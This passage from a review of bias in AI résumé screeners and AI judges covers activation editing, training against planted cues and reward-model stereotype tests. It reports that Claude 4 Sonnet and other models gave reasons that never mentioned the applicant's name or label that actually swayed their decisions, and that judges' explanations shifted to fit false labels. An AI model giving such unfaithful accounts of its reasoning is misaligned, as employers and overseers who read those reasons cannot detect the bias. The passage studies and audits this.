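This result may also apply to judging outputs. Yin and colleagues' prompts resembled the simple hiring test more than the realistic one, so a warning that works in them might fail in a long prompt with a company's own style guide and grading rules.

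### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap that Meta's details had produced. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% rule, so reasoning wasn't a dependable fix either.

The reasoning also didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision on 63 résumés depended on the name at the top, but the reasoning never mentioned this. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance can't explain a gap that large in one direction.

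An employer who reads a screener's reasons one applicant at a time would therefore see nothing wrong. Comparing the reasons for the same résumé under two names might reveal the bias, for example if the screener cited a short job history against only one of them. But that comparison requires a paired audit, which would already have detected the bias from the decisions.

Judges of model answers also often leave the cue out of their reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines what happens to those reasons when the cue changes. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document, labelled as written by a language model or an older summarising program. In most experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels were the only real difference. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of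 cases after seeing false labels and then the correct ones.

The wording of the explanations could also shift to match the label when the verdict stayed the same. This happened in about 43% of such explanations from Mistral 7B, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges. Tapwal and colleagues also report an overall change in wording so large that, by their own formula, the explanations before and after would be nearly opposite in meaning. That is hard to believe when both support the same verdict.

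Asking the judge for more structured reasoning made some biases worse. To measure bias, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, and checked how far verdicts moved towards it.

| Procedure | Shift from padding | Shift from confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Reasoning through four criteria, then a verdict | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
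| Quoting evidence first, then scoring from it | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

The criteria were accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judge may have used them to justify rewarding the cue, since extra words can be mistaken for completeness and a confident tone for fluency. In the last procedure, the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it scores the summaries only from them.

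Quoting first also made ties much more common. Without labels, judges that quoted first declared a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. Each pair consisted of two paraphrases, so a tie was the right answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether judges that quote first can still pick the better of two unequal summaries. The paper gives no margins of error.

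A screener could likewise quote the lines of a résumé that meet each requirement before scoring it. No one has tested whether this helps, and the applicant's name could still influence which lines the screener quotes.

### Editing race and gender out of the internal state

Karvonen and Marks's fix changes the numbers inside the model, rather than the prompt, as the model processes an application. It repeats four steps at every layer.

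1. Run the model on short invented cases in which names or other details suggest a person's race or gender. Average the model's internal state over all the cases for one group, such as White people, and do the same for the other. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. This adjustment, called whitening, stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
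3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model reads a real application, shift its state v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In an invented example with two numbers per state, the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 3), so the difference is (3, 2). If the first number normally varies by 1 and the second by 0.5, whitening turns this difference into (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at 7 and 3.6 along this direction, so the midpoint is 5.3. An application with the state (6, 4) lies at 6.8, which is 1.5 past the midpoint. The edit subtracts 1.5u and leaves (5.1, 2.8), which lies at 5.3.

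The real edit sets the state to the midpoint along the race and gender directions at every token. Every application then has the same race value and the same gender value, whatever the name, and the rest of the state is unchanged. A simpler method sets these values to zero, which left some Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero can be far from any value the model normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

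The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using invented cases and tested them on real résumés with different prompts, so the edit did not depend on specific wording. They cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that only halved the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

The fix lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

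The edit also worked when the résumé had no name. Karvonen and Marks added a line saying the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but a direction built from race labels should have little effect on a preference for prestige. The edit has an advantage over blinding, which would have to delete the college.

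The method requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of commercial models don't have. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. They also didn't test whether the edited models chose better candidates.

Of these fixes, editing has the most similar evidence for judging humans and judging models. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, subtracting a cue's direction undid about half of its effect on scores for model answers. But the two studies used different cues, directions and models. Nobody has applied the race direction to a judge of chatbot answers, or a citation direction to a résumé screener.

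### Judges retrained to return probabilities

Typed decision models are also changed judges, since most are retrained language models. Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias when they were confident that a cue had wrongly affected at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. Each of the eight models showed a bias by this standard in three to eight of twelve tests. All eight reacted to position and emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

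Every prompt instructed the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names. None of the five ordinary judges from 2026 had a position bias under this instruction, but all eight decision models did. The instruction about length failed even with the ordinary judges, all of which marked down a good answer when it was padded.

Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were retrained from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the ordinary judges. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the two decision models. Retraining may have added this bias, but the decision models also received the question in a different form and wrote no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

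Decision models and ordinary judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and a prompt's effect on one correlated at 0.95 with its effect on the other. Adding a decision model to a panel of ordinary judges may therefore add less independence than their different designs suggest.

Notes about identity, such as one calling an assistant a refugee, changed no more verdicts than the neutral control note. Lukassen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are fair, because identity in real text appears through names, dialect and topics. They didn't test the models on applicants.

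### Training against planted cues

Developers can also train a judge to resist cues. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve biases, including race and gender. They started with pairs of better and worse answers and had GPT-4o write additional flawed answers that carried a cue, such as a confident tone. For cues such as the order of the answers or a claim that most people prefer one, they changed the prompt instead.

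For judges that write out a verdict, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded choosing the better answer. For reward models, they used an objective that raises the good answer's score above those of all the flawed answers at once. The test measured how many correct verdicts became wrong after they added a cue.

| Judge | Ordinary training | Training against cues | Accuracy afterwards, no cue | Accuracy afterwards, with cue |
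|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, written verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement in the Qwen reward model came from the new data, which cut the rate to 14.4% even with the ordinary training objective. Agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench fell moderately, by 2.6 to 4.0 points, while both reward models improved slightly on RewardBench. Too much of the new data did more harm. When the judge with written verdicts trained on equal amounts of new and ordinary data, its score on RMB, a general benchmark, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

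The last two columns suggest that the training overcorrected. A judge that ignored a cue would be about equally accurate with and without it, but these judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate with it. None of the 18 judges that Zhou and colleagues tested without this training improved in this way. In training, cues such as a confident tone had been added only to flawed answers, so the judges may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer. The test also added these cues to the worse answer, so this habit would raise accuracy.

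For gender and race, however, the training data put identity statements in flawed answers, while the test put one, such as "I am a woman", at the start of the better answer. A judge that had learned to distrust such statements would do worse on this part of the test. The paper gives only overall results after training, so readers can't tell whether that happened.

Copying this method for hiring could be harmful, because if a developer planted women's names only on weak résumés, the screener could learn to reject women. A safer design would put every cue on strong and weak applications equally often, so that no cue predicts an application's strength. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their judges only on model answers.

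### From surface cues to stereotypes

The reward model OffsetBias-8B offers the most direct evidence on whether training against one kind of bias reduces another. Its developers trained it on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks attractive but contains a serious error. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) includes it in a test of 27 models that score answers.

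One of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests gives a context, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man", and compares the scores for a next sentence that fits a stereotype ("He came here illegally") and one that contradicts it ("He is a legal citizen"). OffsetBias-8B scored the contradicting sentence higher in about 70% of the pairs about race and 73% of those about religion, the strongest such preference of all 27 models. It was also evenly balanced between men and women in a test that changed only pronouns. They conclude that the training appears to carry over to other biases.

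OffsetBias-8B may have acquired a different fault instead. In another comparison, it preferred an irrelevant sentence, such as "The knee was bruised", to a coherent but stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. Four of the five models studied in detail chose the coherent sentence 87% to 95% of the time. Across 16 reward models, stronger avoidance of stereotypes tended to accompany a weaker preference for coherent sentences, with a correlation of 0.63. Training that repeatedly marked down attractive answers might have taught OffsetBias-8B to reject whatever seems to fit best, which would often include stereotypes.

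The wording of the prompt may also matter. InternLM2-7B, another reward model that avoided stereotypes and favoured irrelevant text, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, this fell to about 13%, and the model went from avoiding stereotypes overall to slightly preferring them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not repeat this check with OffsetBias-8B.

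The improvement also didn't extend to gender stereotypes. OffsetBias-8B still preferred sentences that matched them, as did all eight of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores.

To show that the training caused the pattern, a study would have to compare the same model trained with and without the OffsetBias data. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for their two reward models, and the data lowered the share of overturned verdicts only from 33.3% to 29.6% in one and from 31.2% to 27.7% in the other. Those figures combine gender and race with seven other biases, so they don't show whether identity bias fell. Both studies tested only how models score text, not whether the same training would change how they score job applicants.
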